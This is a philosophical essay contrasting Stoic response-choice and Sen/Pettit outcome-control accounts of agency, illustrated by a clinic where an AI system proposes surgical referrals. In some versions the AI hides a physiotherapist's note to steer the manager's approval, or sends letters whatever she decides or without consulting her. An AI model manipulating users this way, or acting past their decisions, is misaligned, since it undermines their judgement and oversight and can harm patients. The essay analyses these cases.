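# Where human agency lies: control over outcomes, choice of response, and what each means for AI systems

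## The question, and a case that separates the two answers

Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely undergoing what happens. The word has very broad uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes a fire as active towards the log it burns, and a cat stalking a bird as acting in a sense in which the fire does not. Most philosophical work concerns only what people do on purpose, and philosophers have long disagreed about where the agency lies in such cases. Some, above all the Stoics, place it in how a person judges and chooses her response to whatever happens (the response-choice account). Others, in a line of thought that Amartya Sen and Philip Pettit have developed, place it in her power to bring about one outcome rather than another (the outcome-control account).

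In ordinary life, choosing a response and controlling the outcome usually go together. When a person decides to shut a window, the window shuts. But when she learns the facts through an AI system, or relies on one to carry out her decision, she can easily have one kind of agency without the other.

### Four versions of one clinic

At a hypothetical clinic, an AI system reads each patient's record and proposes a referral to a specialist. A manager presses one button to approve the referral or another to reject it. Today's patient has back pain, and the system proposes a spinal surgeon.

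In version A, she reads the record and makes up her own mind, and her approval or rejection determines whether the letter is sent to the surgeon.

In version B she judges for herself as before, but the referral goes out whatever she decides. Perhaps someone set up the software to send each letter as soon as the system proposes it, so her button only adds a line to a log. She may or may not know this.

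In version C, the buttons work, but the system selects and frames what she sees on the screen so that she comes to want what it proposes. It puts the worst pain scores at the top and the physiotherapist's note that the patient is improving behind a link that few people open. She sincerely approves the letter, and it goes out because she approved it.

Version D has both faults. The system steers her view of the patient, and the letter would go out anyway.

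Her decision and its effects have four stages. She forms a view about whether this patient should see a surgeon (judgement), decides to approve or reject (choice), and presses a button (act). The letter then goes out or it doesn't, and the patient ends up in the surgeon's waiting room or somewhere else (outcome). She presses a button on purpose in all four versions, so the act alone does not distinguish them. They differ in the stages before and after it.

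On the response-choice account, agency lies in judgement and choice, while on the simplest form of the outcome-control account, it lies in the link from choice through act to outcome.

| Version | Her judgement | Her decision takes effect | Response-choice account | Simple outcome-control account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | her own | yes | agency intact | agency intact |
| B | her own | no | agency intact | agency lost |
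| C | steered by the system | yes | agency damaged | agency intact |
| D | steered by the system | no | agency damaged | agency lost |

A is clearly fine and D is clearly not. The two accounts differ on B and C, with B acceptable under only one of them and C under only the other.

The table comes from two rough tests. The test for outcome control is whether the letter would have gone unsent if she had rejected the referral. In B it would have been sent anyway, so when she does approve, the outcome matches her decision only by coincidence. The test for response choice is whether she would have wanted the opposite if the system had proposed the opposite for the same patient. In C she would have. This second test is rougher, because good advice from a colleague can also change someone's mind, and no one thinks that taking good advice destroys agency. The word "simple" matters because a defender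 of outcome control can add conditions on how the decision came about, which make it harder for C to pass the first test.

### Action as intentional doing

Both accounts build on a fairly settled view of what an action is. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that she raises it. The usual answer is intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* credits this standard conception to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who wrote in the 1950s and 1960s. On their view, an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. Suppose someone turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar she didn't know about. Alerting the burglar was unintentional, but it is still something she did, because it is the same event as turning on the light, which she did intentionally. Acting intentionally is closely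 tied to acting for a reason, which typically means having a goal and a belief about how to reach it. Davidson added that the desire and the belief must cause the movement, and philosophers have since struggled to say what the right kind of causing is. Davidson's own example of the wrong kind is a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but it was not an action.

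By this standard the manager acts in every version. Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, and in C the manager can answer by pointing to the pain scores. *Conceptualizing Agency*, by Zhang and Varshney, describes a man who lets an AI tool draw part of his sketch. When someone asks why he shaded it that way, he can only reply that the tool did it. The manager can give reasons, but her problem is that the system selected which ones she would have.

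In B, she also presses "reject" for a reason. Philosophers dispute whether she thereby rejected the referral or only tried to, because they disagree about where an action ends. So she meets the standard view's threshold for agency in both B and C, and the accounts disagree about what agency involves beyond that. The threshold may also be an awkward starting point for anything that isn't human. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency.

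### Neighbouring words

Writers on this subject often use agency, control, autonomy, freedom and responsibility interchangeably. This causes trouble in the clinic case, because we would judge the same version differently depending on which term we used.

Control is always control over something, and a person controls a thing to the extent that how it goes depends on her. In B the manager controls the button and the log, but not the letter. People also have a kind of control over their own minds. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi calls this evaluative control, the ability to form and revise one's take on things, and distinguishes it from the voluntary control people have over their limbs. C interferes with evaluative control but not with voluntary control. A complaint that someone has "lost control", without saying of what, could therefore describe B or C equally well.

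*How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) traces autonomy to Greek words for self and law, and agency to a Latin verb for setting in motion or doing. A person is autonomous when she governs herself by her own judgements and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides autonomy into the capacity to rule oneself and the independence of one's deliberation from manipulation. In C the manager is a competent adult who reasons well, so she keeps the capacity, but she has lost her independence on this referral only. Autonomy can fail in a single area, just as an addicted smoker may be autonomous in general and still be unable to govern that one habit. Thinking harder might not restore the manager's independence. One influential theory makes a desire a person's own if she endorses it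 on reflection, and the manager would say she stands by her approval if asked. Critics reply that manipulation can taint the reflection as easily as the desire.

Engineers use the word "autonomy" differently. They mean that a machine operates without human involvement or, in the wording of *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), without external guidance. This kind of autonomy comes in degrees, and a system that sends referrals all night with nobody watching has a great deal of it. That doesn't show whether the system has values of its own, or any values.

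Freedom concerns whether a person can act on her desires, while personal autonomy concerns how she came to have them. A prisoner with firm convictions of his own is unfree but autonomous in many respects. On a thin conception, freedom is the absence of constraints. A richer conception also requires the power and resources to achieve what one wants. Nobody stops the manager in B from pressing "reject", so on the thin conception she is free to reject, but on the richer one she is not free to stop a referral.

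The person responsible for something is the one who properly answers for it, in praise or in blame. Some philosophers tie responsibility closely to autonomy, but institutions also assign it on other grounds. The clinic's rules might make the manager answerable for every letter sent under her name, including the ones in B that she tried to stop. Responsibility is harder to assign in C. Suppose the surgeon performs a needless operation. The manager approved the referral, and a more suspicious manager might have opened the link, but the evidence she relied on was arranged to get her approval.

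### AI assistants and AI agents

In its basic form, an AI assistant uses a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, to answer requests in writing. If someone asks which patients on a list need a surgeon, the assistant writes an answer, and the person decides what to do next.

An AI agent also takes actions. In *Agentic AI*, an explanatory article from the French data protection authority, Darous (2026) explains that the language model in such a system typically receives a request and breaks it down into steps. It carries these out by calling tools, which are other programs that search the web, run code, send an email or book an appointment, and it observes the results as it goes. Some steps may wait for a person's approval. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools available to such systems, gives the example that a language model can describe an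 investment strategy, while an agent can place the trades. The study also notes that an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure it, and that powerful tools alone do not make it autonomous. The same system at the clinic could therefore be set up to wait for the manager's approval or to go ahead without it.

No definition of "AI agent" is generally accepted. Lassiter and Bent compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's emphasizes systems that direct their own processes, "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks". The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, in pursuit of specific goals. People also often call a plain chatbot a "conversational agent". Darous usefully distinguishes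 systems that only supply information from systems that change something outside the conversation. Calling a system an AI agent does not settle whether it is an agent in the philosophers' sense.

In the clinic, an assistant would write a recommendation and leave a person to send the letter. An agent could send the letter, book the surgeon and notify the patient. Version B requires some of the agent's abilities, because the letter has to go out without the manager's consent. A system that only displays text can bring about Version C, so a rule that restricts only AI agents would not cover it.

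### Why the definition matters in practice

Documents about the risks of AI mostly do not specify whether they mean B or C. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a structured survey of expert opinion, with 272 participants. One of its risks is "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems, systems making decisions that diminish human control, and people coming to feel disempowered. An expert alarmed by that entry might be worried about B, C, or the feeling of disempowerment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) comes closer to separating B from C. Under risks to human autonomy, it lists effects on people's ability "to make informed choices and act on them", where C impairs making informed choices and B impairs acting on them.

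Research on human-computer interaction (HCI) has the same problem. Bennett and colleagues reviewed 161 papers on human agency and autonomy from 32 years of that field and found explicit definitions in only 58. They then sorted the papers by what the authors seemed to mean, allowing a paper to fall into several categories. They found that 122 papers were about carrying things out, 99 about making decisions, and 41 about whether outcomes fit the person's values, regardless of whether she helped cause them. Only 24 dealt with how technology shapes the values themselves. These categories roughly match the stages of the clinic case, and the least covered, the shaping of what a person wants, is where C does its damage. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports that HCI authors still often use "agency" and "control" interchangeably, but if agency is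 just control over outcomes, then C is not a loss of agency.

A clinic's choice between the two answers also affects how it judges a given tool. Zhang and Varshney borrow the term "mechanistic agency" for the ability to get things done, and argue that an AI tool can increase it while weakening the user's understanding of what she is doing and why. A clinic that cared only about getting things done would see no drawback in such a tool.

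If the clinic's board wants to restore its manager's agency, the repair depends on how she lost it. In B, she needs a "reject" button that works and a delay before any letter leaves. In C, she needs the whole record, in an order that nobody has tuned to persuade her, and time to read it. Neither repair fixes the other problem. An auditor who counts how often the manager's decisions took effect will give C a perfect score. The problem in C will show up if the auditor has her judge a sample of patients without the system's framing and compares those judgements with the buttons she pressed on the day, but this check will miss the problem in B.

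## Agency as choosing one's response

The fullest version of the response-choice account comes from Stoicism, which Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BCE. Among the Stoics, Epictetus (50s CE to about 135) put it most forcefully. He was for part of his life the slave of an official at Nero's court, and he taught philosophy after gaining his freedom. His student Arrian wrote up the lessons as the *Discourses*, from which the much shorter *Handbook* derives.

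Epictetus begins *The Handbook* by separating what is in our power (opinion, impulse, desire and aversion) from what is not (the body, property, reputation and public office). He says that nobody can obstruct our opinions and desires, while others always have power over our bodies and offices. In his view, people who keep the two categories apart will never be compelled, and people who confuse them will end up blaming gods and men.

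Epictetus bases his division on a theory of how an action comes about. The division is surprising because most people would say that shutting a window is in their power, and many would say that their desires are not.

### From impression to impulse

On the Stoic theory, an action begins with an impression that something is so. Davies (2022), in *Prohairesis, Voluntariness and Virtue*, gives the example of a person looking at a book in plain view. It seems to her that there is a book in front of her, but she has not yet judged whether this is true. Human impressions have the content of a statement and can be about values as well as facts. *What Is and Is Not in Our Control*, from Dickinson College Commentaries, gives the examples "Here is a table" and "Money is a good thing".

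The person then assents to the impression, which means accepting it as true, rejects it or suspends judgement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoic Philosophy of Mind*, treating assent as a separate step allowed the Stoics to explain how someone can entertain a thought without believing it. Diogenes Laertius, in *The Cynics and Stoics*, reports that the Stoics counted knowing when to give or withhold assent among the virtues.

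If a person accepts an impression that something is worth doing, an impulse follows and moves her body. In version A of the clinic case, the record gives the manager the impression that this patient ought to see a surgeon. She accepts it, which produces an impulse to approve the referral, and she presses the button.

Other people can affect which impressions reach her and can hold her hand away from the button, but Epictetus thinks they cannot interfere with what happens in between. Davies quotes an exchange in which a student asks what happens if he has an impulse to take a walk and someone stops him. Epictetus answers that the other man can stop his body, as he could stop a stone, but not his assent.

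Epictetus calls the faculty that assents and forms impulses *prohairesis*, which is translated as "will", "volition", "decision" or "choice". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus*, the word usually refers to the capacity for choosing, and less often to a particular choice. Epictetus identifies the person with this capacity, and says that a student is not flesh or hair but *prohairesis*.

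The opening chapter of the *Discourses*, *Of the Things Which Are in Our Power* in the Standard Ebooks edition, argues that this faculty, reason, is special because only it can examine itself and judge the use of all the other abilities. Grammar is enough to choose the words of a letter to a friend, but not to decide whether to write to him, and music is not enough to decide whether now is the time to sing. Epictetus imagines Zeus apologising that he could not make the human body free as well, and offering this faculty as compensation. A tyrant may chain his leg, Epictetus says, but "not even Zeus himself can overpower" his will.

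The same chapter has a story about Agrippinus, a Roman whose trial was under way in the Senate. He said he hoped it would go well, then went to exercise and take his cold bath. When a messenger told him he had been condemned, he asked whether to exile or to death. The messenger answered that it was exile and that he would keep his property. "Let us go to Aricia then," Agrippinus said, and suggested having dinner there. On Epictetus's view, he lost nothing that was his, even though he had no say in the verdict.

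### Assent in a determined world

The Stoics also believed that fate determines everything, including what people assent to. Cicero set out an objection to this in *On Fate*. If everything happens by fate, everything has a prior cause, including our desires and the assents that follow from them. If the causes of our desires lie outside us, our desires are not in our power, and neither are our assents or our actions. It would then be unjust to praise or blame people for what they do.

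Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BCE, accepted that every assent has a prior cause but denied that this takes it out of our power. He distinguished between the cause that starts something and the principal cause, which explains why it continues as it does. A push starts a cylinder rolling or a top spinning, but the capacity to roll or spin comes from the object's own nature. An impression acts on the mind in a similar way, but whether the mind assents depends on what that mind is like.

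The Roman writer Gellius, in *Noctes Atticae* (translated 1927), describes how Chrysippus applied this to blame. Chrysippus compared wrongdoers who plead fate to criminals who take refuge in a temple. He held that fate supplied the occasion for the crime, but that the crime itself came from their own character.

Given its shape and the slope, the cylinder was always going to roll. For the Stoics, an assent is up to us if it comes from our own judgement, even if we could not have withheld it with the same character and the same impression before us. They did not require that we could have withheld it, because that would bring uncaused events into the world. "Choosing one's response" is therefore a slightly misleading name for their view.

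Cicero thought that Chrysippus had unintentionally supported necessity, and Gellius repeats the verdict. The cylinder did not choose its shape, and Chrysippus himself said it was fated that bad characters would do wrong. Epictetus has a partial answer, which is that reason, unlike a cylinder, can examine and correct its own earlier judgements, so a person's character can improve over time. But whether someone ever starts correcting herself presumably depends on the character she began with, so luck seems to affect the will itself.

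### "In our control" or "up to us"

The Greek phrase behind "in our power" is *eph' hēmin*. The Dickinson commentary translates it as "in our control", and popular books on Stoicism call the doctrine the "dichotomy of control". Other translators, including A. A. Long in 2018, prefer "up to us".

Tremblay, in *What Many People Misunderstand about the Stoic Dichotomy of Control*, argues that Epictetus's doctrine is about which things depend on us as their cause, not which things we control. The preposition *epi*, as Epictetus uses it, can mean "to depend upon". Tremblay gives the example of a man who gets angry when someone insults him. Someone else might hear the same insult and stay calm, so the anger depends on the man's own beliefs about what has happened to him.

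Tremblay argues that no definition of "control" picks out the things the Stoics considered up to us. If controlling something means being able to decide it on the spot, then a bad temper or an addiction is not in our control, because nobody can simply decide to be rid of one. The Stoics knew this and still said that a person's temper is up to them. If controlling something means having a strong influence on it, then a footballer controls how well she plays, but the Stoics would not call that up to her, because flu or a sprained ankle could stop her playing well. Tremblay instead counts something as up to a person if nothing outside their character, choices and beliefs could prevent it.

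Living Stoicism's *What is Controlling What?* (2023) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Epictetus's list amounts to the faculty of reason. If we control our reason, something must do the controlling, something else must control that, and so on without end. I don't think this argument is needed, and it proves less than Tremblay's, since revising one's own opinions is an ordinary kind of control that requires no second controller.

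If "up to us" is the right reading, as the grammar and the bad-temper case suggest, a person who cannot calm down at will has not failed as a Stoic. Her temper is hers to work on, and the work may take years. The choice of reading also affects what the two accounts of agency disagree about. On the "control" reading, both sides think that agency is control, and the Stoics merely think we have very little of it. If "up to us" is right, the Stoics are claiming that agency means being the source of something, and a person can be the source of a response she cannot control.

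This has an awkward consequence for version C of the clinic case, in which the system arranges the evidence so that the manager wants what it proposes. Another manager might have seen the same screen and opened the link to the physiotherapist's note. Tremblay's reasoning about insults therefore implies that this manager's approval was up to her. Epictetus could agree that her agency is impaired in C, but he would blame her own hasty assent. That seems harsh, because he also held that people assent readily when they notice no conflict with what they already believe, and the system gets her approval by hiding the note that would have shown her a conflict.

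### Kant, Sartre and Frankl

Immanuel Kant, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), argued that a good will is good because of how it wills, not because of what it achieves. Even if a "stepmotherly nature" left a person unable to accomplish anything, he wrote, her good will would still shine like a jewel, provided she had summoned every means in her power and not merely wished.

Kant's claim is about moral worth, and someone could accept it while thinking that agency extends well beyond the will. He also disagreed with the Stoics about happiness. They held that virtue is enough for it, whereas he thought that a good person could be miserable and would then be missing something that matters. Nor would he have accepted the Stoics' cylinder analogy. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he mocked the idea that something is free because the causes of its motion lie inside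 it, calling this the freedom of a turnspit, which also turns by itself once someone has wound it up.

Jean-Paul Sartre came closest to the slogan that agency is choosing one's response. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943) he wrote that "success is not important to freedom". He held that to be free is to determine oneself to want something, whether or not one gets it. A prisoner, in his example, is always free to try to escape. Sartre thought it would be absurd to say that the prisoner is always free to walk out, and trivial to say that he is always free to long for release. A choice, for Sartre, has to include the beginnings of an action, because otherwise it would be no different from a dream.

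Sartre places agency at the start of the act, slightly later than Epictetus does. He also rejected the idea that responses flow from a settled character, because he thought people make themselves what they are by choosing. His account has no equivalent of the rational order that, for Epictetus, makes some responses correct. Sartre's prisoner looks for a way out rather than aiming to be at peace with the prison, as Epictetus's does.

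Viktor Frankl was a psychiatrist who survived Auschwitz and other Nazi camps. In *Man's Search for Meaning* (1946), he recalled prisoners who walked through the huts comforting others and giving away their last piece of bread. He wrote that they were few, but they proved that everything can be taken from a person except "the last of the human freedoms", the choice of one's attitude.

Frankl thought that what happened to people in the camps mattered, not only how they responded to it. He thought that people should remove the cause of their suffering where they can, and that bearing it needlessly is masochism. He also thought that prisoners needed a future to hope for. One of them dreamed that the war would be over for him on 30 March 1945. As the day approached with no sign of liberation, he fell ill on the 29th, and by the 31st he had died of typhus. Frankl believed that disappointment had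 lowered the man's resistance to the disease. Epictetus would have warned him not to let his hopes depend on a date he couldn't control. Frankl's testimony is good evidence that some people kept their freedom to respond in terrible conditions, but it can't show that all the others could have.

### The argument for placing agency in the response

Epictetus never sets his argument out formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

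1. If something outside a person can hinder a thing, that thing is not fully her own.
2. Something outside her can hinder her body, her property, her reputation and the success of whatever she does.
3. Nothing outside her can hinder her response, meaning her assent and the impulse that follows it.
4. Agency lies in what is fully one's own.
5. So if she has any agency, it lies in her response.

The conclusion follows if the list in (2) covers everything other than the response. The trouble is in the premises.

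Premise 1 claims more than it seems to. Suppose a guard could have locked a door but didn't, and a woman walked out through it. It would be odd to tell her that the walk was not fully hers because he might have stopped it. Aristotle would have counted it as up to her. Davies distinguishes what Aristotle thinks is necessarily up to us, such as a decision, from what is only sometimes up to us, such as an action, which somebody may prevent or force. Even Chrysippus called some actions up to us when we are their cause. Epictetus used "up to us" only for what is up to us in every possible case, and premise 1 depends on that stricter usage. In version A, a power cut could have stopped the letter to the surgeon, but there was no power cut, and it's hard to see why the mere possibility should make sending the letter any less the manager's doing.

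Epictetus supports Premise 3, the famous one, partly by appealing to what a decision is. If something outside a person had forced a decision on her, it would not have been a decision. That may well be true, but other people may still be able to take away her capacity to make decisions.

Epictetus's view is easiest to apply to threats. In the first book of the *Discourses*, he considers a man who gives in for fear of death. Epictetus says the man was compelled by his own judgement that giving in was better than dying, not by the threat. A manager who approves a referral because her boss would otherwise sack her has made a decision, though a coerced one.

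Severe pain is a harder case. Commenting on Tremblay's essay, the physician Ronald Pies objected that a cancer patient's pain depends partly on her outlook, but also on how far the disease has spread in her bones and how good her painkillers are. Tremblay replied that she doesn't control the sensation but does control her judgement that it is bad. He argued that the sensation can't be the only cause of the judgement, because people in similar pain respond so differently. I find this only half convincing, because these differences show that character matters at ordinary levels of pain, but not that it still does at the worst levels. Tremblay himself grants that extreme pain seems to force us to judge it bad. Sartre would have denied even this, since he held that a victim who breaks under torture could always have held out a moment longer, but someone who is already delirious can't choose to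 hold out.

The Stoics disagreed about the effect of drugs. In another passage of his *Lives*, Diogenes reports that Chrysippus thought a person could lose her virtue through drunkenness or melancholy, while Cleanthes, his predecessor as head of the school, thought she could not. Chrysippus's answer fits the rest of the theory better. The Stoics believed that the soul is a physical thing, a warm breath that runs through the body, so one would expect wine to affect it as it affects the rest of a person.

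Mental illness raises the same difficulty, and it can last for years. In *The Enchiridion, or Manual, of Epictetus*, another translation of the *Handbook*, Epictetus says that sickness impedes the body but not the faculty of choice, unless that faculty consents, and he gives lameness as an example. Psychosis, though, affects the faculty that is supposed to consent. Epictetus tells his students to stop each impression and test it, but a person with a delusion may do that and find that the delusion passes the test.

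Indoctrination leaves people able to judge but corrupts the standards they judge by. A Stoic can reply that people can use reason to examine those standards too. Sometimes they do, and they leave cults. But they often need to meet someone or read something from outside first, and a competent indoctrinator prevents that.

So (3) is false as it stands, but it's still true that nobody can produce a person's response without going through her judgement, as long as she can still judge. The letter to the surgeon is different, because the software can send it without consulting her. This difference is a reason to think that her response is part of her agency, but not that nothing else is, which is what the argument requires. Since both the response and the outcome can be interfered with, vulnerability to interference doesn't distinguish them.

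### The inner citadel

Isaiah Berlin attacked the view on political grounds in his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). He described a person who, when the world blocks his desires, withdraws into an "inner citadel" and gets rid of any desire that a tyrant could frustrate. He compared this to a man with a wounded leg who cuts it off instead of trying to heal it, then trains himself to feel that he never needed it. Berlin thought this was a sublime version of sour grapes and that, carried to its conclusion, it would end in suicide, because a living person always has something left to lose.

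Berlin then imagined a tyrant, or a "hidden persuader", who conditions people into wanting the life he has designed for them. If freedom means having no frustrated desires, he has set them free, because they now want nothing that he refuses them. Berlin later saw that his own lecture had come close to defining freedom this way, and that the definition would allow a slave to become free by learning to be content. In the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), he corrected it by arguing that freedom depends on how many doors are open to a person, whether or not she wants to go through them. Desires that shrink to fit what is available are also a problem for the outcome-control account.

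The objection is a little unfair to Epictetus, who did not think contentment was enough for freedom. If a slave is happy because his master is kind, his happiness depends on something his master can withdraw, and Epictetus would call him a slave to that kindness as well as to his master. For Epictetus, a person is free only if her judgements about what is good are true. The conditioned subjects fail this test because they have learned to prize what the tyrant hands out. But if a tyrant taught his subjects Stoicism well, they would pass. Epictetus would have to say they were as free as anyone can be, and he would readily accept that conclusion. Berlin objects to the view because it leads to this conclusion.

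### The archer

Berlin's picture of withdrawal suggests that a Stoic will stop trying to change anything. The Stoics had heard this complaint, and their best-known answer is in Cicero's *On Ends*. An archer does everything he can to shoot straight. Doing so is his ultimate aim, and he selects hitting the target but does not desire it for its own sake. A gust of wind may carry the arrow wide, but he has still done well. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the Stoics cared about whether a person's choices fit together, and not about whether she got what she chose.

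The archer needs a target to shoot well, and the Stoics explained the choice of targets through what they called preferred indifferents, which are things worth pursuing even though happiness does not depend on them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists health, wealth and education as examples, with sickness, poverty and ignorance as their dispreferred opposites. Epictetus compared a good life to a ball game in which the players know the ball is worthless but still chase it as hard as they can.

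The Stoics also advised acting "with reservation". Seneca's example is a man who says that he will sail unless something prevents him. He prepares fully for the voyage but doesn't tell himself that he must arrive. Acting with reservation fits Epictetus's advice to wish for things to happen as they do happen, which otherwise sounds like advice to do nothing. Chrysippus said that he would keep pursuing what is natural, such as health, as long as he did not know what was fated. If he learned that he was fated to be ill, he would want to be ill.

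Together, these replies refute the charge of passivity. In version B, the referral goes out whatever the manager decides. If she knows this, she hasn't done everything she can by pressing "reject" and going home. She should also call the surgeon's office, warn the patient and complain about the software. If she doesn't know, she acted well, but something outside her control prevented the result she intended.

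Plutarch, a Greek critic of the Stoics, thought it absurd to say that the archer does everything he can in order to do everything he can, rather than to hit the target. The ball game is a good reply to this objection. A tennis player may care most about playing well, and she can only play well by trying to win each point. But nobody is hurt when she loses a point, whereas if the manager fails, a surgeon may operate on a patient who was getting better. That patient would think it strange if the manager regarded the quality of her own decision as what ultimately mattered. The Stoic can answer that caring for patients is part of the manager's role, and that she will work for this one as hard as anyone would. That answer settles how she will behave, but it can still feel as though she has mistaken the purpose of her work.

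The archer helps much less against Berlin's main point, because doing everything one can is a standard that adjusts to what one can do. If an owner takes away his slave's bow, the slave has fewer things he can do, but he can still do all of them. The Stoic will agree that a bow is worth having, since it is a preferred indifferent, and may even campaign for its return. But he can't say that losing it made the slave less of an agent. Likewise, a Stoic on the clinic's board could vote to repair the manager's dead "reject" button for the patients' sake, but not to restore the manager's agency, because on his view she never lost any.

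## Agency as control over outcomes

*Concepts and Measures of Agency* (Alkire, 2008) begins with the story of Frederick Douglass to explain why poverty researchers want to measure agency. While still a slave, Douglass fought back against a master named Covey, and he later wrote that from that day he might be a slave in form, but never again in fact. Epictetus might have thought this resolution enough, but Douglass did not, and he escaped and went on to campaign for people who were still enslaved.

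On the outcome-control account, the escape made Douglass more of an agent, as well as safer, because he could now decide where to live and whom to work for, and his decisions would take effect. But controlling an outcome is easy to confuse with causing it, or with getting the outcome one wants.

### Causing, controlling and getting what one wants

Suppose a fault in the clinic's software makes both of the manager's buttons send the letter. Whichever button she presses, she causes the letter to go to the surgeon, but she doesn't control whether it goes. In version B, where the letter goes out whatever she does, she doesn't even cause it to go. If she happens to approve that day, she still gets what she wants.

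A person can also cause exactly what she wants and still not control it. Joshua Shepherd's *The Shape of Agency* (2021) describes Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who hits the tee more often than the ball during practice. A film has convinced him that he only needs to believe in himself. He shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run and swings, and the ball lands just beyond the fence. Frankie's intention caused the home run, but Shepherd denies that he controlled it, because he couldn't do it again.

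Shepherd turns this thought into a measure. Keep Frankie's intention fixed and vary the circumstances: the pitch comes in a mile an hour faster or an inch higher, or his muscles are a little more tired. The proportion of cases in which he succeeds is his degree of control. More exactly, a person has control to degree *r* over reaching a goal, in a set of circumstances *C*, if three conditions hold:

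- she reaches the goal in a proportion *r* of the cases in *C*;
- *C* is well selected;
- in every case, a plan that includes the goal helps to cause what she does.

If Bill aims for the bullseye in 100 varied throws and hits it 11 times, his control over hitting it is 0.11. He also lands 46 darts within an inch of it and 82 within five inches, so he has much more control over roughly where the dart goes.

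The measured level of control depends heavily on which circumstances are included. A set containing only Frankie's home run and one miss would make him look as if he succeeds half the time. Shepherd wants a set so large that adding more cases would barely change the result, and a clear statement of what varies and what stays fixed. Even then, one person can have different success rates in different sets of circumstances. A dart player may be good in his own pub and poor everywhere else. Shepherd sees no need to average these rates into one basic level of control, since the average would hide the reason for the difference.

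The faulty buttons show a gap in this measure if the question is whether the letter goes. The manager succeeds every time she intends to send it, so by this measure she has perfect control over sending it, even though she cannot stop it. Shepherd accepts a similar result for an angel balanced so precariously on a pin that any movement will make it fall. If the angel intends to fall and does, he says, nothing went wrong in how the intention led to the fall.

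The philosopher John Bishop, whose account Shepherd discusses, instead holds that a person exercises control only if her behaviour would have changed to match a wide enough range of other intentions, had she had them. Shepherd agrees that someone who could carry out only the exact plan she has would not have much control over her behaviour, but he treats this as separate from control over carrying out one plan. The manager needs both kinds of control. The letter has to follow her decision on busy days as well as quiet ones, and it has to do so whether she approves or rejects.

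### Getting one's way through other people

Most of what people want to happen depends on other people's actions. As Alkire explains, the economist Amartya Sen therefore distinguished two parts of agency in lectures published in 1985. A person has direct control if she makes the choice and carries out the procedure herself, whether or not she gets the result. She has effective power if things turn out as she would have chosen "and because of it", whoever carries them out. If a manager sends a letter and the surgeon's office loses it, the manager has direct control without effective power.

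In *Capability and Freedom*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) discusses one of Sen's examples of effective power, an unconscious patient who doesn't want a certain treatment. The doctors think he is less likely to recover without it, but they respect his preference. Although he makes no choice at that moment, Sen thinks the doctors are serving his liberty. "To see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate," Sen wrote. He said the same of policing. A person who doesn't want to be mugged gets her way when the police keep the streets safe, even though the police exercise the control.

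Some power of this kind belongs only to groups. No single resident can choose how the police patrol a city, so Sen thought we may have to ask what all or nearly all residents would have chosen.

In a fifth version of the clinic case, version E, the system has analyzed years of the manager's decisions. It always correctly predicts what she would decide about each patient if she read the record, and it sends or withholds each letter accordingly, without asking her. She therefore has effective power but no direct control.

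It matters that the system works from a prediction about her. If it followed a medical textbook, and she happened to agree with the textbook, the letters would match her wishes only by coincidence. If she then read a new trial and decided that most patients with back pain should see a physiotherapist first, the letters would change in version E but not in the textbook version.

Sen's unconscious patient differs from the manager in version E in two ways, so his case may not show that her agency is complete. Nobody could ask him what he wanted, but the system could easily ask her. He also already had a preference about the treatment, while she has only a general way of deciding and has never thought about the patient in question. The system acts on a judgement that she would have made but that nobody has made.

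Sen himself gives a reason to think that something is missing when he suggests, in *Freedom of Choice* (1987), that choosing may be a valuable activity in itself. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the first could have eaten, and Sen counts these as different ways of living. He writes that choosing to do something is not in general equivalent to doing it. The manager in E gets the letters she would have chosen without having chosen any of them.

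So she has lost some agency, even though she still has complete power over the outcome. How much she has lost depends on the decision. Few managers would object if software ordered the printer paper this way, but judging whether a patient needs surgery is part of her job, and she might have wanted to phone him first. If agency were only power over outcomes, she would have lost nothing, which is hard to believe.

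### Decisive preferences

In the 1990s, the philosopher G. A. Cohen criticised Sen for often claiming to find indirect freedom where people had merely got what they wanted. Pettit offers a stricter definition that would rule this out. On his reading of Sen, a person is free on a question if her preference, meaning her disposition to choose one thing over another, is decisive. A preference is decisive if the result matches it because it is her preference, and would have matched the opposite preference too. The result also must not depend on anyone else's favour.

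A person's control over a result is direct if her own choice settles it, and indirect if it depends on how she would have chosen. With indirect control, someone may act on what she says now or on instructions she left earlier. An employee may guess what she wants, knowing that she will sack him if he guesses badly. Or she may accept an arrangement only because it gives her what she wants, and be ready to change it if it stops. Control is active when her preference steers the result, but Pettit calls this last kind virtual control, because her preference isn't steering anything as long as things go well.

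In a later chapter, *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* (2009), Pettit treats the distinction between active and virtual control as independent of the one between direct and indirect control. That gives four combinations, all possible at the clinic. In version A, the manager's control is direct and active. If she approved routine letters out of habit but would stop and think if one looked odd, her control would be direct and virtual. If a secretary followed the manager's written instructions, the manager's control would be indirect and active. If a system followed its own rules, and the manager read a list of its letters every week and would switch it off if she disliked what she saw, her control would be indirect and virtual.

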